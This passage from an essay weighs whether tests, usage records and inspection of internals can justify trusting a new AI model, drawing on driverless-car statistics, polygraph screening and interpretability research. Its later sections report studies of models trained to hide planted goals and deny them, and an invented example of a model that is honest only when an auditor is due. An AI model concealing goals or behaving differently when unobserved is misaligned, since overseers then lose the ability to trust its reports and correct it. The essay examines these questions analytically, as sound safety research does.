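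Kwon was the one who answered for the break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he opened his testimony with an apology and promised that OpenAI would immediately tell affected organizations about such incidents. The pressure seems to have had some effect. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. So feedback does reach the developer, and such faults may come to light much sooner in future.

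A delay of 54 days isn't unusual by human standards, since a careful embezzler can go undetected for years, so the objector can fairly say that the Medicare case shows a weakness of feedback in general. But colleagues and auditors have had a very long time to learn where bookkeepers hide things, while OpenAI built its alarm for training runs only after the harm had occurred.

### A large record that belongs to the old model

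The objector's best reply is that models receive far more feedback than people do. If you talk to a friend ten times a day for thirty years, you have about 110,000 conversations. A model that has a million conversations a day passes that number in under three hours. Its users are also of all ages and temperaments, and they put it in situations that no single friend would see. The objector concludes that if long acquaintance can justify trust in a person, a record of this size can justify trust in a model.

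This is a strong reply for faults that users notice and dislike. For other faults, the number of conversations overstates the evidence. If people notice and report only a fraction d of a model's faults, n conversations without a report count as n × d clean tests, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 / (n × d) on how often the model has a fault. If people report every fault, a million conversations without a report give a bound of 3 in a million. If they report only one fault in a thousand, the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, the same as for 1,000 thoroughly checked conversations with no faults. For a fault that users enjoy, d may be close to zero.

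A developer can raise d by searching its records, but that takes a lot of work. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, and that it had informed more than 100 organizations. The record of the Medicare break-in existed from the first day, but it became useful feedback only when a person or program checked it.

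A defender can also reply that the record belongs to the old model. A successor has had no conversations with users when the developer decides whether to release it. Users had known GPT-4o for almost a year by April 2025, but that didn't protect them from the update. Many didn't know they were talking to a different version, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it prominently. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training. At that pace a version lasts about ten weeks, so a fault that takes 54 days to find would go unnoticed for most of the time that version was in use.

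The objector can answer that a new model builds up its own record very quickly. With a million conversations a day, a fault that users dislike will produce complaints almost at once, as happened with GPT-4o. The successor's lack of a record therefore matters most when the developer is deciding whether to release it, and for faults that are rare, that users like or that nobody sees. A gradual release helps with rare faults, but it can fail with faults that users like if the developer mainly measures user approval, as happened in OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update.

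The old model's reputation may still be some evidence about the new one, because the same developer made both. Similarly, an owner has some reason to trust the sixth bookkeeper from an agency whose first five were honest. But if the agency has started choosing bookkeepers by how much clients enjoy their company, the owner can infer much less about the sixth from the first five.

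## Compare what a mistaken judgment costs

If an owner misjudges a bookkeeper, one firm loses money. A fault that a developer misses in a successor model is present in every copy, and millions of people may use the model. A defender of the untestability argument can grant that we learn as much about a model from tests as we do about a bookkeeper from a year of work, and still say that this is enough evidence to hire a bookkeeper but too little to release a model.

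Suppose a person and a model each lie 1 time in 1,000 when the truth would be embarrassing. A person who faces that situation ten times a year will tell, on average, one such lie in a century. A model that faces it ten million times a year will tell an average of 10,000 a year.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the model does the work of a million people. A million clerks who lied at the same rate would also tell 10,000 lies a year between them, and a customer would run the same risk with a clerk as with the model.

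The difference is that the clerks don't all share one fault. Suppose 1% of clerks lie in a tenth of these situations and the rest never do. A bank with a million clerks will have about 10,000 liars, who will tell about 10,000 lies a year. If the bank instead uses one model with a 1% chance of the same fault, there is a 99% chance of no lies and a 1% chance of a million a year. The average is 10,000 in both cases, but the bank's mistakes about individual clerks largely cancel out, while a mistake about the model would apply to every customer.

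How much worse this is depends on the kind of harm. A million wrong answers about account fees may be about a hundred times as bad as 10,000. But if a million customers hear on the same morning that the bank is running out of money, the bank may collapse. However, a fault that every copy shares is easier to notice and can be quicker to fix, as OpenAI's one-day rollback of GPT-4o showed.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

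A developer whose model will answer ten million questions has to worry about failures that a thousand test questions will probably miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to estimate them in advance. A tester normally asks each question once and records whether the answer was harmful. The paper instead measures how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for making chlorine gas, even when the probability is tiny. It finds that the highest of these probabilities rises fairly regularly as the number of questions grows.

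Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst question in 100 has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it falls by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst question in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who asked the first 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers.

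When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of comparisons, 72% of forecasts of the worst question's risk were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low. Each forecast depends on the ten riskiest questions in the test set, so a few unusual questions can make it inaccurate.

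This method helps with scale, but it depends on later questions coming from the same source as the test questions. It would not have revealed the fault in the copies of BERT that failed when subject and object were swapped, because the standard test didn't include such questions.

### What a driving test leaves out

Driving is a useful case because people and machines now do it on the same streets. In the United States, a teenager can get a license after a road test that takes less than an hour. An objector can ask why a driverless car should need more testing than that.

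One answer is that the road test is only part of what the law requires. A 12-year-old who drove perfectly still wouldn't get a license, because applicants usually have to be at least 16. The age limit is a proxy for maturity the test doesn't measure, including the ability to recognize that something is wrong or to improvise when another driver does something strange. Age is an imperfect guide to maturity, and many states restrict new drivers for a year or two. But examiners know roughly what 16-year-olds are like, and they can't learn anything comparable from the age of a car's software. The closest substitute is evidence that the software's developers worked carefully.

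If mileage were the only evidence, a driverless car would need an enormous amount of it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so the probability of a death per mile was p = 1.09 × 10^−8. The rule of three, in its exact form, gives the number of miles n that the cars would need for 95% confidence:

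n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, and about 96 people would die over that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough evidence that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

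No person could meet the 275-million-mile standard either. People drive about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to an estimate in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), so driving that far would take more than 300 lifetimes. The objector is right that we trust individual drivers on far less evidence, but we also know how people in general drive from the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans cover each year.

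### How much confidence to start with

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what an engineer might know about a car before road tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, added this knowledge as a prior. Suppose the developer aims for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, with a death rate of ε = 1.09 × 10^−10 per mile. Before testing, an engineer has confidence θ that the car meets this goal, perhaps because it has a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop.

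The engineer may have no idea how dangerous the car is if it misses the goal. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume whatever makes the final confidence lowest. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to catch. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds that the car is safe by about 1 + p − ε, so n miles multiply them by about e^(n(p − ε)). For 95% confidence, the odds have to rise from θ/(1 − θ) to 19, and solving for n gives

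n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

| Confidence before road tests (θ) | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. An engineer who starts out undecided needs almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's mileage. One who starts at 95% needs no miles, because she is already confident enough.

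This helps explain why a short road test can be enough for a person. An examiner can see within ten miles that someone doesn't stop at red lights, but ten miles without a fatal crash is almost no evidence that the driver won't cause one later. So the examiner's confidence that a new driver won't kill anyone must come mostly from knowledge of other drivers.

Zhao and colleagues also considered a new version of a car, which is close to the problem of a successor model. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence given a 90% prior. If the engineer is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no road tests. If the engineer is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the engineer had a direct reason to think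 the old version met the safety goal, but can judge the new one only by comparison with the old.

Even a much longer record for the old version can't remove this doubt. If the engineer isn't certain that the new version is as safe as the old one, the mileage the new version needs falls at first as the old version's record grows, but eventually rises again. This is because an extremely good record makes it likely that the old version is almost perfect, and the new version could fall well short of that. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit when a car moves to a new driving environment. In its example, 200 successful trials in the new environment give 84.4% confidence without any evidence from the old one. Adding a thousand successful trials from the old environment raises this only to about 89.9%, and further trials there add little.

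In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025), one of Zhao's coauthors, discusses Kalra and Paddock's work and compares the problem to certifying an airliner. The regulator can see afterwards that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but has much more difficulty telling in advance whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions. Developers who replace an AI model face the same difficulty.

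### What the driverless record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The test program has since become Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent company. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million. At the recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, they would have passed 275 million in early July.

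But passing it doesn't prove that the cars cause no more deaths than people do. The newspaper report *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo car from behind, falling into the road and being struck by another car. Waymo may not have been at fault, but a rate that counts every death has to include this one. If it were the only death, the cars would need about 435 million miles for 95% confidence, up from 275 million. The calculation also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, but Waymo keeps updating its software and moving into new areas.

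The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance on similar streets, while its cars had about 3. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, independently found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. For crashes of every kind, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

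According to Infobae, the institute's president, David Harkey, thinks the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The article also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that summary figures can be used as publicity and can obscure unusual cases. Other critics it cites point out that Waymo's cars have expensive sensors and automatic braking, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers.

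Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where its cars had trouble. Starting November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways after three entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into such zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo had already suspended freeway trips in May because of construction zones and resumed them in the summer. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* adds that Waymo was still working on a remedy and that the fault had caused no collisions or injuries.

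If one person keeps driving into construction zones, the state can take away that person's license. Here, three cars were enough to raise doubts about thousands because they all run the same system. Shared software lets a company correct every car at once, but the correction can also fail in every car. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations federal regulators were examining happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March 2026.

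The driving record is therefore good evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they have driven most. It supports a claim of equal or better performance within a stated range of conditions. An objector can cite it to show that finite evidence can justify trusting a machine even when lives are at stake, but most of that evidence comes from after the cars had started carrying passengers.

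### Jobs in which one person can do great harm

A misjudged person can do serious damage. In March 2015, the copilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spent years selling secrets to the Soviet Union, which executed several of the agents he betrayed. He passed two polygraph tests while spying.

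A polygraph records breathing, sweating and other bodily reactions while someone answers questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated what could happen if an agency used it to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. With a fairly accurate test, the result depends on how suspicious a reading must be for an employee to fail.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
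|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Accuse few loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, only about 1 in 200 employees who fail is a spy. A pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200, but two spies pass and still have access to secrets. With the second setting, a pass lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,250. The council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

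A test for a rare but serious fault in models has the same problem. If few models have the fault, even a fairly accurate test will raise many false alarms for each faulty model it catches. And if the fault is dangerous enough, even a small chance that a model has it despite passing the test may be too high.

Institutions that give people jobs in which they could do serious harm also limit what one person can do. Intelligence agencies try to give officers only the secrets they need. The US military doesn't let anyone handle a nuclear weapon alone, and launching a missile takes more than one officer. After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times.

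Suppose each of two officers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing to misuse a weapon. If their intentions are independent, the chance that both are willing is 1 in 100 million. Two copies of the same model don't offer that protection, because whatever leads one copy to approve a dangerous action will probably lead the other to do the same. Two models from different companies may be better, but they can also share faults. A human supervisor would be more independent, as long as the supervisor checks what the model does.

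So the reply from stakes separates jobs in which one mistake does limited harm from jobs in which it could be disastrous, whether a person or a model does the work. An objector can accept every precaution for a powerful model and point out that we take similar precautions with pilots. But the precautions we take with pilots also show that, when enough is at stake, people demand more evidence than would satisfy a bookkeeper's employer.

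### Whether higher stakes take away knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what someone knows or only what they should do. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley imagines that Hannah wants to deposit her pay on a Friday, but the line at the bank is long. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Stanley thinks she knows that the bank will be open tomorrow if little depends on the deposit. But if she will miss an important payment unless the money is in her account by Monday, he thinks she doesn't know it, even though her evidence is the same.

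Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a similar view by arguing that if you know something, you can reasonably rely on it when you decide what to do. Hannah can't reasonably rely on the bank being open when a mistake would have serious consequences, so she doesn't know that it will be open.

If they are right, a café owner might know that a model is honest enough to answer questions about the menu, while a bank with the same test results doesn't know that it is honest enough to advise a million customers. A defender of the untestability argument could then explain why the tests give the café owner knowledge but not the bank, without claiming that models are harder to judge than people. But the same would be true of people, since an airline might not know that a pilot is reliable on evidence that would be enough for a taxi company to know that a driver is.

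Critics reply that people can know something and still have a duty to check it. In an example from the philosopher Jessica Brown, a surgeon who knows which kidney is diseased should still look at the patient's notes before she operates. On this view, the bank may know the model is honest but should still test it further. It also seems odd that Hannah could lose knowledge just because a bill arrived, when she has learned nothing new about the bank's opening hours.

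A developer can act sensibly without settling this dispute. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, based on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses; they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Even then, whoever decides whether to release the model has to consider how much harm a mistake could do.

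The calculation can be simple. Suppose that releasing a good model brings a benefit B, and releasing a faulty one causes a loss L. If the chance of a fault is q, releasing the model is worthwhile on average when

(1 − q) × B > q × L, or q < B / (B + L)

If the loss from a fault would be nine times the benefit of using the model, the model is worth using only if the chance of a fault is below 10%. At 999 times the benefit, the chance has to be below 1 in 1,000. Doubling the number of customers may double both the benefit and the loss, which would leave this limit unchanged. The limit becomes stricter only if the loss grows faster than the benefit, as it might when every copy fails at once.

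Scale makes further testing more worthwhile, because the cost of a test doesn't rise with the number of users. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault, and another $100,000 round of tests would catch such a fault half the time. On average, the tests prevent 0.5% of the possible loss, so they are worth buying if that loss is above $20 million. An owner whose bookkeeper could steal $50,000 shouldn't pay for them, but a developer whose model could do $1 billion of damage should. The developer can therefore have good reason to demand more evidence than the owner, even if both are equally sure of their judgments.

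### When the standard should be higher for algorithms

This reasoning fits Zerilli and colleagues' proposal that the strictness of a standard should depend on the stakes. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree that transparency matters most when decisions affect people's lives, but think algorithms sometimes need a higher standard than people for reasons besides the stakes. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its beliefs and aims and explaining it by its design.

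In the first situation, beliefs and aims don't explain enough. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down. The plane crashed, killing 189 people. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it would leave out what an engineer needs to know, that the design let a single broken sensor cause a disaster.

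Sometimes we need this kind of explanation for people too. If someone with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities without meaning to, it would be misleading to look for a reason in their beliefs. But Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that we often can't explain in detail how a brain produced an action, whereas engineers can usually say more about an algorithm's design. Engineers can also change that design more easily than we can change a brain, so they are more responsible for what the algorithm does than we are for what other people do.

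In the second situation, the program is what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a "proper" black box. An image-recognition program might detect dogs by combining the colors of hundreds of pixels in a way that matches no human concept. Software can produce an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but nobody can check whether that explanation reflects how the program reached its answer. They argue that until better methods exist, people have to explain such a program by its design.

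Neither argument shows that tests predict a model's behavior less well than a person's. An investigator could know exactly why one plane crashed without knowing how often others will crash. People can also use a long record to predict the behavior of a program that nobody can explain. But an explanation can show where else to expect a failure. Other 737 Max planes had the same design, and less than five months after the Lion Air crash, the same stability system contributed to a second crash, which killed 157 people.

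## Count the evidence that exists for models and not for people

Most of the comparisons so far favor judgments about people over judgments about models. But testers can gather evidence about a model that no employer could gather about a bookkeeper. They can put the model in the same situation thousands of times from the same starting state, change one detail while keeping everything else the same, and give two models identical inputs. They can also read every parameter and every activation (an intermediate number calculated in producing an output).

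### The same situation a thousand times

Suppose a customer pays an invoice twice by mistake, and the new bookkeeper tells him. The owner of the business has seen one honest act. He can't rerun the day to find out whether the bookkeeper was tempted to keep quiet, or whether she told the customer only because an auditor was due that week.

Suppose an old model and its successor do the same job, and a tester runs each 1,000 times in three versions of the situation. The table shows invented numbers for how often each model tells the customer.

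| Situation | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor is due this week | 998 | 997 |
| No auditor is due | 996 | 940 |
| No auditor is due, and the firm is short of cash | 995 | 700 |

A tester who ran each model once in the first version would almost certainly see two honest acts. Even in the last version, the tester would see the successor act honestly in seven of ten single runs. A thousand runs would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. Comparing the rows then shows that the successor's honesty depends on whether anyone is likely to check and on how much the firm needs the money.

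Repetition also shows how much a model's answers vary between runs, which a tester must know before concluding that two models differ. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the actions of US presidents. Two runs of the same model on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Different models mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, but two settings of Claude Opus differed by only 0.38, about as much as two runs of either setting. A tester with only one score from each setting could easily have mistaken that noise for a difference in political judgment.

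Thousands of runs of one situation can still mislead, because the model may recognize the test or may differ only in other situations.

### Two models, the same questions

Testers can also look for differences without deciding in advance what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 prompts from real conversations to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the descriptions into hypotheses. The researchers then tested these hypotheses on 500 other prompts and found changes that nobody had documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

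Testing a hypothesis on new prompts guards against patterns that appeared by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses this safeguard, typically forming each hypothesis from 20 pairs of answers. An owner who gets a bad impression of a bookkeeper in the first week can't rerun that week to check whether the impression was due to chance.

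The method failed on a model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume its users were women. It correctly reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but it missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues investigated and found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to the prompts used, and that few of those prompts gave it a reason to. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption.

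Asking models identical questions can also help with the shortage of priors about them. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared 32 models from six families on the same 10,000 prompts. Models from the same family gave similar answers, and the differences between families shrank over time. This is some reason to expect a successor to resemble its predecessor. But the comparison measures how similar the sentences are, and a sentence that gives a false account balance can be very similar to one that gives the true balance.

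### Brain scans and ordinary traits

Scanning a person's brain would add very little to what an employer already knows. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used scans of about 50,000 people to measure how strongly brain differences correlate with differences in thinking skills and mental health. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01. The strongest correlation between a single brain feature and a single trait that held up in a second group was 0.16. Combining many brain features raised the best correlation to 0.39, for intelligence based on learned knowledge.

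In the earlier bet on which of two people would score higher, you would win 55% of the time with a correlation of 0.16 and 63% with 0.39. Smaller studies had reported stronger links, but with the usual sample of about 25 people, chance alone can shift a correlation by 0.5 in either direction. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, reply that studies combining many brain features don't always need thousands of people. Smaller samples would make the research cheaper, but an owner needs the correlation to be strong as well as reproducible.

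Personality seems even harder to read from a scan. Rauland, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome*, tried to predict the Big Five traits from maps of the brain's wiring, with 426 people in the main group. They tested 3,420 combinations of traits, groups and methods, and most of the predictions had almost no correlation with people's real scores. The same methods predicted thinking skills markedly better, so the scans did hold some useful information. Current methods may still be missing a link with personality. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, which is about a different kind of scan, explicitly leaves that possibility open.

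### When changed character leads to a scan

Doctors do look at the brain when someone's character changes in certain ways. People with the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia may lose sympathy for others, become apathetic or start acting on impulse. A doctor can make a "possible" diagnosis from three of six such features. A "probable" diagnosis also requires a decline in everyday functioning and typical changes on a brain scan.

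*Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Urso, Giannoni‐Luza and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of earlier studies. The criteria for a possible diagnosis identified 94% of patients with the disease but correctly ruled out only 60% of those without it. For a probable diagnosis, the figures were 90% and 85%. In a clinic where 100 of 300 patients have the disease, a possible diagnosis would be right 54% of the time (94 out of 174) and a probable one 75% of the time (90 out of 120). The margins of error are wide, and the evidence of functional decline may explain part of the improvement.

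Even with a scan, doctors can be wrong about the cause. All 110 patients in a study by Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025), *Fourteen years later*, had shrinkage at the front of the brain. Pathologists later examined the brains of 27 who had died, and 8 had Alzheimer's disease instead of frontotemporal dementia. Doctors initially misdiagnose 50% to 71% of people with the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), according to *Quantitative assessment of brain atrophy in bvFTD*.

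In these cases, the doctor starts from a change in behavior and uses the scan to help explain it. This method wouldn't help an owner whose bookkeeper has always stolen, because the bookkeeper's behavior at work has never changed.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can deliberately give a model a fault and see whether auditors find it, but nobody can test background checks by making an honest bookkeeper dishonest. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways and to keep this goal secret. Four teams investigated without knowing the goal, and three found it.

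People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents investigated the same model many times, each starting from scratch. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were one for examining the model's internals and one for searching its training data, whereas an owner can't search everything a bookkeeper has ever read. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the results may be too favorable.

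Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much broader test. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each version not to admit the behavior. An AI agent questioned each version, in some runs with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

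| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Write the beginning of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Adjust the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three successful cases, a second AI model generated a wide variety of prompts for the tool. None of the three tools reads activations, but nobody can use them on a person. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs. None of the tools that examined the model's internals helped.

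Those tools did help with some other models. One was skeptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws, and the agent found this through ordinary chat in only 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that breaks activations down into recognizable topics, the agent noticed that AI regulation kept coming up, asked about it and identified the behavior in 8 runs. It did so in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, though it reached 15 with two of the prompting tools.

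How much it helps to inspect a model's internals seems to depend on how the model acquired the fault. On models that learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools that examined internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned it from sample conversations and had the same training against confessing, those tools made almost no difference. The models that learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confessing were the hardest in the set, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who wants to check a successor for accidental faults doesn't know which of these cases it resembles.

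The success rates also leave out false alarms. The agent always made ten guesses, and every model it investigated had a planted fault, so the results can't show how often it would report a fault in a model that had none. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

### Comparing the insides of two models

Ideally, a developer would compare a successor's internals directly with the old model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended a method for doing this to models with different designs. They trained a separate program to reconstruct both models' activations from recurring patterns called features. The program could use some features only for the first model, some only for the second and the rest for both, so a pattern that mattered in only one model should end up among that model's own features.

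The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Without looking for political differences, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. They then changed the strength of these features while the models answered questions. Changing Qwen's feature switched its censorship of sensitive topics on and off, and strengthening Llama's made it assert American superiority.

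Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing internals could have revealed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before its release. Nobody has shown this, and the models they compared were small. In a simulation where they knew the right answers, their method found more of the real differences than the standard one, but it also usually raised more false alarms. A tester can follow up a false alarm, but finding no differences is harder to interpret, because two models could share every feature and still differ in how readily they use one of them, such as a feature connected with lying.

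Inspecting the internals of two models with similar test scores can also reveal a larger difference between them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two models whose accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. When the researchers checked whether the models used the intended method internally, one passed 76% of the time and the other 59%.

### A probe that failed on unfamiliar data

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports a small pilot that the objector can cite, with a result less favorable to inspecting a model's internals. The pilot used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and two sets of factual questions. It compared predictions based on the model's behavior with those of a probe, a simple formula trained to make predictions from the model's activations.

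A Brier score measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened, so lower is better. On unfamiliar data, the probe scored 0.501, which the paper calls chance, while the behavioral features scored 0.104. One version of the score adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so always predicting 50% gives 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. On that version, always giving the true outcome a probability of about 77% would give a score of about 0.104.

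The gap is large, but it comes from one small model and one simple kind of probe. The paper concludes that the ranking of methods changes with the conditions, so behavioral features may not always rank first.

### Whether human practice sets the standard

The objector may say that if we trust people without scanning their brains, we should be willing to trust models without inspecting their internals. A defender of the untestability argument can reply that we judge people by their behavior only because we have nothing better. Before X-rays, doctors had to find fractures by feeling the limb, but a doctor who has an X-ray machine should use it.

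The evidence mostly supports the defender's premise. Brain scans reveal very little about ordinary traits, and doctors use them when they help, as with frontotemporal dementia. Intelligence agencies have used the polygraph despite its poor accuracy. If a scan could reliably identify dishonest applicants, some banks would probably want to use it, though privacy would be a good reason to stop them.

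But if a set of tests gives good grounds for believing that a successor is honest, those grounds don't get weaker because the developer could also have inspected its activations. A doctor who can feel a broken bone has good grounds for a diagnosis whether or not the hospital has an X-ray machine. The premise supports only the more limited conclusion that the developer may be careless not to inspect the activations if inspection is inexpensive and informative. Evidence of how informative it is has to come from results like those in AuditBench, because being able to read the activations doesn't show that anyone can interpret them.

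Access to a model's internals also helps the objector. Santos-Grueiro's theorem leaves a gap only when nothing else constrains behavior outside the tests. Knowledge of how a model works could provide such a constraint, and the owner has nothing similar for the bookkeeper. If inspection improves enough, people may have better grounds for trusting a model than a colleague.

### Checking inspection against behavior

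Doctors can trust X-rays because surgeons have compared the images with real bones. A method for inspecting models needs a similar check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, gives one measure of whether an explanation is useful:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people correctly predict a model's answers 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one, the explanation scores 15 percentage points for usefulness. An explanation that makes people feel they understand the model but doesn't improve their predictions scores zero. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four common families of methods for explaining models by whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether other researchers can reproduce them and whether they predict behavior. None clearly meets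 all three standards.

Evidence from a model's internals may also fail to persuade people unless behavior backs it up. Suppose a lie detector for models flags one as suspicious, but nobody can find anything it has done wrong. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that the reading probably wouldn't convince enough people to take a costly step like withdrawing the model.

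The objector can therefore say that inspection is still subject to the limits of testing. If researchers check a lie detector on 1,000 known lies, they have run a finite number of tests. The detector might still fail on the next lie, as the probe failed on unfamiliar data.

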